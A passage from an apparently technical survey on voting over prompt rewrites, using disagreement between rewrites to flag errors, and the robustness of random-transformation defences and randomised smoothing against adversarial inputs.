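Changing a prompt's format can improve accuracy more than voting over rewrites in the same format. On graphs with 16 nodes, Qwen2.5-7B counted the edges at one node correctly 59% of the time when the prompt listed each edge as a pair of nodes, and voting over sixteen rewrites in that format did no better. When the prompt listed each node's neighbours instead, a single greedy answer was right 95% of the time, since the model only had to count the entries in one list. But the same change reduced its accuracy at counting all the edges in the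 graph from 81% to 15%, because every edge now appeared twice.

### Paraphrases, typos and repeated questions

Kozodoi and colleagues tested rewrites that can be applied to ordinary questions. They took 400 questions from each of six benchmarks, which cover English exam questions, exam questions in 14 other languages, exam questions with images, competition mathematics, film reviews, and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned step by step before answering, with the same amount of randomness under every method, so a vote over rewrites had all the variety of resampling plus any the rewrites added.

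The table shows the gain over a single call, averaged over the six benchmarks. The last column shows how often the combined answers were not unanimous, excluding the film reviews.

| Method | Gain (points) | 95% interval | Questions with disagreement (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrases | 1.8 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 27.4 |
| Typos | 1.2 | 0.3 to 2.2 | 37.8 |
| Resampling | 0.9 | 0.0 to 1.8 | 22.8 |

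About half of the gain from paraphrasing would have come from asking the same question again (resampling). The other half, 0.9 points, is about 21 of the 2,400 questions. Kozodoi and colleagues report that the difference between paraphrasing and resampling is significant at the 5% level, but that the difference between typos and resampling is not.

The disagreement rates help explain why the advantage is small. Random decoding alone split the answers on 22.8% of the questions, and paraphrasing raised this by only 4.6 points. On the mathematics questions, paraphrasing raised the rate only from 7.4% with resampling to 8.3%, while typos raised it to 38.0%.

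The budgets were only roughly equal. Paraphrasing takes one extra call to write the paraphrases, and the researchers chose two, four or six answers separately for each method and benchmark, averaging 4.3 for paraphrases, 5.3 for typos and 4.7 for resampling. On the mathematics questions, paraphrasing did best with five answers, while resampling was still improving at ten and had nearly caught up. Part of paraphrasing's advantage there is that it reaches the same accuracy with fewer answers.

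Resampling did best with two answers per vote on both the multilingual questions and Humanity's Last Exam, which is hard to interpret. A vote between two answers, with ties broken at random, is on average exactly as accurate as one answer, because it amounts to picking one of the two at random. Any improvement from resampling with two answers would therefore be luck. However, an appendix counts one more answer in each vote than the main text does, so these votes may have included three answers, which could produce a real gain.

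Changing the text and the image together did worse than changing either alone. On the exam questions with images, accuracy was 66.1% with one call, 67.1% with resampling, 67.6% with altered images and 68.1% with paraphrases. When every version had both a new wording and an altered image, it fell to 65.1%. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute the fall to accumulated noise. That is plausible, but the result is only one point below a single call, or four questions out of 400, so chance could also explain it.

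The advantage of paraphrasing shrank as the model improved. The next table shows accuracy on the multilingual questions for three sizes of Claude 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

| Model | One call (%) | Resampling (%) | Typos (%) | Paraphrases (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku | 79.75 | 81.00 | 81.25 | 82.50 |
| Sonnet | 85.50 | 86.75 | 86.75 | 87.50 |
| Opus | 88.25 | 88.25 | 87.00 | 88.50 |

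Paraphrasing raised Haiku's accuracy by 2.75 points over a single call, but raised Opus's by only 0.25 points, or one question. Typos lowered Opus's accuracy by 1.25 points. A single call to the next larger model was more accurate than any of these votes with the smaller model, so paraphrasing makes most sense for users who can't switch to a better model.

Using a stronger model to write the paraphrases didn't help. Haiku averaged 71.5% over the six benchmarks with its own paraphrases, 71.5% with Sonnet's and 71.1% with Opus's. The gains from paraphrasing therefore don't depend on a stronger model clarifying the question for a weaker one.

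### Mixing strategies on olympiad problems

Nitarach varied the prompt more drastically in AIMO 3, a 2026 competition in which programs had five hours to solve 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems on one graphics processor. The program gave each problem to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, eight times and took a vote weighted towards confident attempts. The instruction in the standard prompt was to explore the problem, plan, solve and check. In three alternatives, it was to start with small cases, to work backwards from what the answer must satisfy, or to classify the problem and apply a standard technique.

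| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| Standard prompt every time | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
| Five standard, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three standard, two small cases, two backwards, one classification | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| Small cases every time | 37 |
| Backwards every time | 39 |
| Classification every time | 36 |

The three mixes averaged 39.3, the same as the standard prompt. These data can't support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity made performance worse. Each mix was run only once, and the standard prompt's scores ranged from 34 to 42 over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. A single run of a mix would have to differ from the standard average by about 3.4 problems, or 7 percentage points, to be distinguishable from chance. The 0.9-point advantage of paraphrases over resampling in the Claude Haiku tests would be less than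 half a problem here.

The scores do make a large gain from these mixes unlikely. Nitarach argues that the alternative prompts were weaker than the standard one, so any benefit from more varied errors had to offset their lower accuracy. This is plausible, since none of the three beat the standard prompt when used alone. At a lower randomness setting, where varied prompts should matter more, an even mix solved 36 problems and the standard prompt solved 38, again in single runs.

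Nitarach also argues that the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated, but the per-problem estimates behind this argument depend only on the number of attempts. If v of N attempts are right and p = v/N, the estimated correlation is

r = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)].

The first term in the numerator is the share of pairs in which both attempts are right. Replacing v with Np turns it into p(Np − 1)/(N − 1), and the numerator becomes

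p(Np − 1)/(N − 1) − p² = −p(1 − p)/(N − 1).

Dividing by p(1 − p) leaves −1/(N − 1), and the votes have cancelled out.

For example, if six of eight attempts are right, setting aside one of the six leaves five right among the other seven, so a right attempt seems to make the next one less likely to be right. The formula gives exactly the published values of −0.5 for three attempts, −0.25 for five and −0.067 for sixteen. Nitarach noticed that −0.5 is the lowest possible value with three attempts and relied only on its sign, but the formula always gives a negative value.

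Other figures in the same paper show that errors were strongly correlated between attempts at the same problem. According to the competition's organisers, twenty attempts by gpt-oss-120b included at least one right answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all twenty would fail on about one problem in a million. They all failed on four or five of the 50, so there are some problems that the model gets wrong on nearly every attempt.

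That leaves the competition scores as the only evidence against mixing prompts, though different prompts might not solve those problems either, since a problem may be too hard under any prompt. The choice of model mattered far more than the prompts. With the same eight attempts, the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31 problems on average, about eight fewer than gpt-oss-120b.

### Checking proofs with specialised prompts

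Varied prompts did beat a repeated prompt in a different task, judging whether a proof is correct. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave language models olympiad-level problems with proofs that human experts had graded, in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects.

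The smaller models mainly erred by accepting flawed proofs. They did so 13.3 percentage points more often than the leading models of the time, but rejected correct proofs only 1.1 points more often. Sometimes a model repeated a faulty step and approved it. Other times it supplied a missing argument itself and then treated the proof as complete. Asking the same question again doesn't remove this kind of tendency.

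Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, revise the prompts and the voting rule over 30 rounds and test each version with gpt-oss-120b on 200 graded proofs. The researchers then chose among the best candidates using 400 more proofs. The winning ensemble calls the model twelve times, five times with a general grading prompt and once with each of seven specialised prompts. One of these tells the model to look for the first wrong step, and another tells it to check whether every theorem's conditions hold. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight of the twelve verdicts are favourable.

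On one of the three sets of proofs, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs on which three repeated runs gave the same verdict rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The ensemble also improved other open-weight models, although the search had used only gpt-oss-120b.

Naik and colleagues also ran the best single prompt twelve times to find out whether variety or repetition was responsible. They let this baseline use whichever voting threshold turned out best. The varied ensemble still had higher balanced accuracy and gave more repeatable verdicts for both models they tested this way. A single run of one long prompt containing all the instructions did about as well as an ordinary prompt.

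Unlike a paraphrase, which asks for the same judgement in other words, these specialised prompts tell the model where to look and may also change how strict it is. An earlier stage of the project searched for prompts that find errors. One told the model to assume that a proof is wrong until absolutely convinced otherwise, and some rejected up to 37% of correct proofs. The final search had to balance strict and lenient prompts, which requires graded examples.

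The two olympiad studies provide little evidence about the effect of wording, because their prompts changed the model's approach to the task. Nitarach wrote the alternative prompts by hand, and on their own they were no better than the standard prompt. Naik and colleagues selected prompts that compensated for each other's weaknesses. The competition also asked for a whole number from 0 to 99,999, so wrong answers could be split among many values and lose the vote, whereas in proof checking all wrong verdicts on a given proof are the same.

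### Reasoning first, and combining changes in one input

A user can also use extra computation to get one longer answer instead of several answers. Romanou and colleagues tested this in *Brittlebench* with Claude Opus 4.5, and found that having the model reason before answering barely reduced the performance loss from typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. *Brittlebench* did not test voting.

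Reasoning raised accuracy from 92.0% to 93.0% on the clean questions and from 89.2% to 90.6% on the damaged ones, about as much as voting did for Claude Haiku. Reasoning therefore mostly made the model more accurate rather than less sensitive.

One reason may be that the damage carries over into the reasoning. GPT-5 graded the reasoning from 0 to 100 and gave about two points less on average when the question was damaged. Reasoning that led to correct answers tended to score higher, but GPT-5 saw the correct answer when grading, which may have biased its grades toward reasoning that reached it.

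Romanou and colleagues also applied two changes to the same question, one after the other. This usually did more harm than one change alone, and some pairs lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by about 45 points. The second change rarely offset the first. When using several kinds of rewrite, it is therefore probably better to put each kind in a separate version, so that a vote can outweigh the versions that go wrong, but this does not guarantee a gain. When Kozodoi and colleagues changed either the wording or the image in each version, but never both, accuracy was 66.3%, about the same as with one call.

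### Why the results differ

With enough calls, resampling settles on the model's most common answer to the original version of a question, and rewriting settles on its most common answer over all the versions. The share of questions where these two answers differ limits how much rewriting can gain or lose compared with resampling.

Suppose a yes-or-no question has three equivalent versions, and a model answers the first two correctly 80% of the time and the third 10% of the time. With enough samples, resampling gives the right answer to users who start from either of the first two versions and the wrong answer to those who start from the third. Rewriting gives everyone the right answer, because average accuracy across the versions is 57%. If accuracy on the first two versions is 60% instead, the average is 43% and rewriting gives everyone the wrong answer, while resampling still works for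 two users in three.

A high flip rate in greedy answers can exaggerate how much rewriting can help. If the probability of "yes" moves from 51% to 49% between versions, the greedy answer flips, but resampling either version already produces both answers almost equally often, so rewriting adds little variety. A better measure is how much more the answers disagree across rewrites than across repeated calls. For Claude Haiku that difference was under five points, which fits its small gain from paraphrasing.

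As the edge counts showed, the model doesn't have to be right on most versions of a question, but it has to be competent enough that no single wrong answer is more common than the right one. Claude Haiku's answers varied even more on Humanity's Last Exam than on the other benchmarks, with disagreement on 70% of the questions under paraphrase. But a single call was right on only about 3% of the questions, and paraphrasing raised this to about 4%. Most of the variation was between different wrong answers.

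The quality of the rewrites determines whether the average over versions is worth estimating. Renumbering a graph's nodes preserves the answer exactly and makes no version systematically harder. Paraphrases can change the question's meaning, and typos can make a question harder to read even when its answer stays the same. For a weaker model, the extra votes may still make up for the harder reading, as they did when typos helped Haiku. Opus had less to gain from the votes, and the same kind of typo lowered its accuracy below that of a single call.

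## Disagreement between rewrites as a sign of error

Even when a vote over rewrites is no more accurate than a single answer, how the votes split can help a user decide whether to trust the result. On factual questions, a model that gives the same answer to every wording is more likely to be right than one whose answers vary.

### Vote share and entropy

The *vote share* is the share of answers that match the winning one. The *entropy* also depends on how the losing votes are spread:

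H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of votes for answer c. It is zero when all the answers agree.

| Split of five answers | Vote share | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |

For open-ended answers, the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning is called *semantic entropy*.

### Wording and random decoding

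Neither measure shows why the answers differ. Suppose three models answer four rewrites of a yes-or-no question with these probabilities of "yes":

| Model | Probability of "yes" on each rewrite | U | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

As in the formula for dividing a budget of calls, U is the variance of the probability across wordings, and W is the average variance from random decoding within one wording. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, U + W is the total variance of one answer to a random rewrite. This total is 0.25 for all three models, and over many answers each has a vote share of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. But a user who repeats a single wording sees only the variance from decoding, so model C looks perfectly certain.

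We can estimate the two parts by comparing pairs of answers. Two answers to the same wording differ with probability 2W on average, and answers to two independently drawn wordings differ with probability 2(U + W).

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* describes such a test, with four models, seven wordings of each question and five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% within one wording. By the formulas above, wording accounts for about 62% of the variation in whether this model answers a given question correctly.

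### Using the spread to estimate uncertainty

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sorts methods of estimating uncertainty partly by what they vary, which can be the output, the input or the model's parameters. In *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) compared varying the input with varying the network. Their networks outlined fetal brains in MRI scans. To vary the input, they made 20 predictions for each image on flipped, rotated, rescaled and slightly noisy versions, mapped the outlines back to the original image, and computed the entropy of the predicted labels at each pixel. To vary the network, they used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network on each run.

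With dropout, the uncertain pixels lay mostly along the border of the outline, and the network was often confident about larger areas that it had wrongly included or left out. The predictions on the transformed images had high entropy in many of those areas. Wang and colleagues also divided the standard deviation of the 20 estimated brain volumes by their mean, and this ratio tended to be higher when the outline was less accurate. They found similar patterns for brain tumours. Combining the predictions also made the outlines slightly more accurate. They had trained their networks on the same transformations.

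*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models. In one example, GPT-3 was asked whether Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. It wrongly answered "no" with a probability of 92%, so asking again would nearly always have produced the same answer. On four paraphrases of the question, it answered "yes" twice and "no" twice, each time with a probability of at least 83%. SPUQ measures confidence in the original answer by averaging its similarity to the answers on the rewrites, which gives 0.50 here. The average can give more weight to rewrites that are closer to the original question.

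On five models and four sets of questions, SPUQ cut the expected calibration error by about half on average compared with earlier methods. The benefit levelled off at about five rewrites. Besides rewording the input, SPUQ can raise the temperature, which makes decoding more random, and Gao and colleagues found that this also improved calibration. Tuning selected a higher temperature in all five runs they report for GPT-4.

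Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Mapping from Meaning* by fixing the number of answers and varying only how many paraphrases they came from. They measured uncertainty as the total variance of the answers' embeddings, so similar answers count as partly agreeing. They scored this measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, which is 50% by chance. The table shows results for 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with twelve answers to each.

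| Wordings × answers to each | GPT-3.5 (%) | Llama 2 chat (%) | Llama 2 base (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 12 | 83.5 | 79.2 | 87.5 |
| 2 × 6 | 85.0 | 81.8 | 87.8 |
| 3 × 4 | 86.4 | 82.8 | 88.1 |
| 4 × 3 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 88.1 |
| 6 × 2 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 88.1 |

For GPT-3.5, six answers to six wordings scored 84.9%, better than twelve answers to one wording. Raising the temperature also produced gains, but it lowered accuracy, which paraphrasing did not. Cox and colleagues call their measure calibration, but AUROC measures only how well the uncertainty ranks the answers, not whether confidence matches accuracy.

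Rewording helped the chat model, which had further training on human feedback, but barely helped the base model, which had only learned to predict text. Cox and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback makes models more sensitive to wording. They also report that wording accounts for a larger share of the variance in the chat model. This second result is less convincing because their formula sets the share to one half when all the answers are identical. If they averaged the share over questions, a model that gives identical answers more often could get a higher figure without being more sensitive to wording.

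Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, measured the two sources of disagreement separately, using greedy answers to five paraphrases of a question and five randomly sampled answers to the original. On TriviaQA, disagreement between paraphrases predicted Gemma 3 27B's errors better than disagreement between sampled answers did (AUROC of 76% against 64%). For the smaller Llama 3 8B, disagreement between sampled answers was a slightly better predictor (73% against 71%).

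On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, both measures were close to chance for Llama and well below it for Gemma. Taparia and colleagues attribute this to confident but faulty reasoning. However, the calibration errors for these measures ranged from 0.84 to 0.93, so the uncertainty scores were almost the opposite of the recorded results. A fault in grouping or marking the answers may therefore be a better explanation.

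### Agreement on a wrong answer

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for questions on which a model's greedy answer and fifteen randomly sampled answers all made the same mistake. On science questions, semantic entropy distinguished Llama-3.1-8B's other errors from right answers with an AUROC of 88%, but for these repeated errors the AUROC was 46%. This failure almost follows from the definition, since identical answers have zero entropy and so repeated errors can at best tie with right answers. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones.

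Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course collected, with 50 answers per question in each run. GPT-4.1's answers agreed at least 80% of the time in 77% of its results on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, though newer models have since replaced it. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases.

Reordering the options can expose errors that come from position bias, but a model with a false belief can give the same wrong answer to every rewrite. Participants in Ding's study wrote their own prompts, and on 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tested the question. However, only two or three people tested each question on average, and they changed the instructions rather than the question itself.

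### Reasoning and repeated errors

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes a model repeat the same mistakes. Qwen3 can answer with or without a chain of reasoning using the same weights, so Althoubi could compare the same model in both modes. The study covered two sizes of Qwen3 in each mode and four other models. Each of these eight setups answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 answers in all.

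The main measure was the probability that two different wrong answers drawn from the same problem coincide:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong answers to the problem and nₐ the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If six of the eight answers are wrong, and four of those six coincide while the other two differ from everything else, C is 12/30, or 0.4.

The table shows the average C, first without reasoning and then with it, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right. The first three benchmarks are open-ended mathematics, and the last two are multiple choice.

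| Benchmark | C, 8B model | C, 32B model | Under half right, 8B (%) | Under half right, 32B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11.4 → 3.4 | 11.8 → 3.0 |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 79.8 → 17.0 | 78.7 → 13.9 |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 30.5 → 6.0 | 31.4 → 4.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47.0 → 33.9 | 38.8 → 27.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21.4 → 15.0 | 18.6 → 11.4 |

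In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when the models used reasoning. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be one in 1,024. They aren't fully independent, because both model sizes answered the same problems.

Reasoning also changes which problems the model gets wrong, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems where both modes produced at least two errors. C rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems to include, though some had very few. Only three of the increases were statistically significant on their own, so the evidence is mainly that C rose every time.

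Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which most answers were wrong from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. This left fewer problems where the spread of errors could matter, so coinciding errors may reduce the benefit of voting less than one might expect. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, both for models that reasoned and for those that did not. When some but fewer than half of the answers were right, the right answer won the vote 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

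Althoubi then tried weighting answers by confidence, using seven methods with eight models (counting each Qwen3 mode as a model) on five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes had the same result 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Weighting may help slightly, but any gain is too small to matter much.

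Agreement also predicted correctness somewhat less well with reasoning switched on. Across the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC was 81% with reasoning and 87% without for the 8B model, and 83% with reasoning and 89% without for the 32B model. This difference did not appear on every benchmark.

All of these answers came from repeating one wording of each problem. No published study appears to have tested whether reasoning also makes wrong answers match across rewrites. Reasoning would have this effect if it leads to the same misconception from any wording, but not if early steps specific to one wording determine the answer.

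The closest evidence covers how often answers are right but doesn't show whether the wrong ones match. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* reports that turning on reasoning in Qwen3 raised the share of GSM8K problems the model solved under every wording, but lowered that share by an average of 10.9 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency across logical rewrites from 60.3% to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4's at 86.6%.

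### Referring cases to a person

A user can accept the ensemble's answer when the vote share is above a threshold, and otherwise abstain or refer the case to a person. Suppose a model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions, and on 120 of those it gives the same wrong answer to every rewrite. Its answers also differ between rewrites on 100 questions that the ensemble gets right. Referring every disagreement sends 180 questions to a person and catches 80 errors. Of the 820 answers that remain, 120 are wrong, so the error rate falls only from 20% to 14.6%.

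Requiring unanimity can lead to many referrals. Faghih and colleagues found conflicting results in up to 47% of their paraphrase sets, depending on the model and benchmark. Some of those referrals would be unnecessary, because a paraphrase that changes the question's meaning or confuses the model can cause disagreement even when the original answer is right. Taparia and colleagues suggest asking the user to clarify the question when the wording causes the disagreement. This makes sense if the question is ambiguous, but models also give conflicting answers to paraphrases of clear questions.

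Each model and task needs its own threshold, set on labelled examples. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1's answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 48% of the time, compared with 28% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when it reasoned step by step. On TriviaQA, Taparia and colleagues found an error rate of 83% when both kinds of disagreement were high, and still 17% when both were low.

The method misses errors that don't depend on the wording. Gemma 3 27B, for example, consistently named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first. The method also misses errors by systems that ignore the rewritten part of the input. OpenVLA-OFT, for instance, mostly ignored its instructions on LIBERO-Object.

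A second model can catch some of these errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same mistake on every sample, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made that mistake on only 9.6%. But models from different companies can also make the same mistakes, and Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance.

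## Inputs chosen by an attacker

An ensemble has *average-case stability* if its answer rarely changes when a random rewrite replaces the input. It has *worst-case stability* if no permitted change to the input can alter its answer, even one that an attacker has searched for. Average-case stability doesn't imply worst-case stability. For example, the mean-square bound on sampling error allows large errors on a few starting versions, and an attacker can submit one of those.

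Averaging over a whole group gives worst-case stability under that group's transformations. If a user averages over all 24 orderings of four options with deterministic decoding, no reordering can change the result. But an attacker who can also alter the text of the question can move the input to a different orbit, where the ensemble may give another answer.

The best-studied attacks make small changes to the pixels of an image. The changed image, called an *adversarial example*, looks the same to a person but gets a different label. Such changes can work even on a model that random noise hardly affects. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a classifier multiplies each value by a weight of 1 or −1, adds up the results, and uses the sign of the total to choose a label. Changing every value by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the total by about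 4. An attacker who uses the weights to choose the directions, so that every change pushes the total the same way, moves it by about 1,500. Averaging the total over noisy copies of the image doesn't help, because it cancels only the noise.

If an ensemble reuses the same random rewrites for every input, an attacker who sees enough of its answers could also look for inputs on which those rewrites are unrepresentative. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026), a study of compact random summaries of data, points out that guarantees for randomised algorithms often assume that the inputs don't depend on the algorithm's random choices. This assumption can fail when earlier outputs influence later inputs, as they would in this attack. Drawing new rewrites for each input prevents this attack, but not attacks on the average itself.

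### Random transformations as a defence

Several research groups have tried to protect image classifiers by transforming each input at random, so that an attacker can't prepare for the exact version the model will see. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference, some of which used randomness. Their designers had claimed that the defences would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on hiding or distorting the gradient, which attackers use to work out how a change to each pixel affects the model's error. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

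One of the defences resized each image at random and padded it with a random border. Under its designers' strongest attack, the classifier still got 32.8% of the images right. They had said that an attack covering more of the random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten random trials.

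The defence failed because an attacker can also average over the random transformations. A single estimate of the gradient is noisy, but the average over many transformations is much steadier, just as the ensemble's own answer is. Adding more rewrites to the ensemble therefore also makes it more predictable to the attacker.

The same problem affects models that reveal only their scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that random defences mainly add variance, which an attacker can reduce by averaging over repeated queries. It proposes distorting the scores in a consistent direction instead, because averaging doesn't remove a bias.

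Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested a full ensemble that applied random combinations of blurs, colour changes, rotations and other edits to copies of an image and averaged the predicted probabilities. They first tuned the transformations to make the ensemble as robust as they could. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the standard attack on random defences lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 89.0% to 70.8%. An attack designed for this ensemble lowered it to 6.3% by using less noisy gradient estimates.

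The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and under that attack. *Adversarial training* means training a model on attacked images.

| Defence | Imagenette, unaltered (%) | Imagenette, attacked (%) | CIFAR-10, unaltered (%) | CIFAR-10, attacked (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.4 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Random transformations | 89.0 | 6.3 | 81.1 | 29.9 |
| Both | 88.8 | 8.7 | 80.7 | 41.3 |
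| Adversarial training | 78.3 | 37.1 | 81.9 | 45.3 |

The ensemble made the CIFAR-10 classifier more robust, but adversarial training alone did better under attack on both datasets. Combining the two may have worked badly because Sitawarin and colleagues could run only a shortened attack during training.

A poorly chosen test can make such a defence look almost perfect. A widely used collection of attacks left the Imagenette ensemble with 85.5% accuracy. Those attacks usually stop as soon as the model makes a mistake, which is reasonable for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. But a random defence may not repeat the mistake on the next run.

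### A vote that comes with a proof

A failed attack doesn't rule out a better one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed that a vote over noisy copies of an image can come with a proof that no sufficiently small change will alter the result. The method, *randomised smoothing*, has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
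2. Classify each copy and take the most common class.
3. Use the votes to calculate a lower bound pA on the probability of that class and an upper bound pB on the probability of any other.
4. Calculate the *certified radius*, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Suppose σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No change to the input smaller than 0.64 can alter the class that wins the vote over all possible noise.

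The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An attacker limited to a size of 0.64 could change 100 values by 0.064 each, or all 150,528 values of the image above by only 0.0016 each, which is less than half a step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. In the Imagenette test, the attacker could change every value by 16 steps, a change of size about 24.

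To see where the formula comes from, suppose there are only two classes, A and B. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image, and 90% of the cloud lies in A. When an attacker changes the image, the whole cloud shifts by the same amount and keeps its shape. The shift does the most harm if B lies beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with 10% of the cloud on the far side. That boundary is 1.28σ from the centre of the cloud. After a shift of length d, the probability of A is

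Φ(1.28 − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.5 lowers the probability of A from 90% to 61%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the vote can change.

Cohen and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of the classes is worse, and that the radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from pA and pB, because a classifier with this flat boundary fails just beyond it. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so the method can also certify a black-box model. But it uses the exact relation between the noisy copies of one image and those of another.

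A certificate guarantees that the predicted label is consistent, not that it is correct. For example, a model that labels every image "cat" has an infinite true radius. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the method labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

### What a certificate costs

The user can only estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. They set pB to 1 minus that lower bound. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

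The bound is looser with fewer copies. If the top class wins 90% of the votes and σ is 0.5, 100,000 copies certify a radius of about 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64, but 100 copies certify only about 0.38. Even a unanimous vote of n copies certifies a radius of only σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), where α is the error probability. For α = 0.001, that is 1.5σ with 100 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000, so using 1,000 times as many copies makes the radius only about 2.5 times as large.

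If the vote is too close, the procedure *abstains* instead of giving an answer. On ordinary ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of predictions with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention much more common by moving an image to a point where two classes are almost tied. The true winner may not change, but a limited sample can't establish it. A system that must always act on an answer therefore needs a larger margin or a safe response to abstention.

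Noise also hides detail that the classifier needs. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using the best tested noise level for each radius. Cohen and colleagues trained the network on images with the same amount of noise.

| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57 | 19 | 0.50 |
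| 3.0 | 44 | 12 | 1.00 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76% of ImageNet photographs right, so protecting against even the smallest of these changes lowers accuracy by about nine percentage points when nobody is attacking.

### Classifiers that the user can't retrain

Most classifiers have never trained on such heavy noise, so they label the noisy copies badly. The proof is still valid for them, but pA is so small that the certificate is useless. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) solved this by cleaning each noisy copy with a separate network, a *denoiser*, before passing it to the unchanged classifier. The denoiser and the classifier together count as one model, so the same proof applies.

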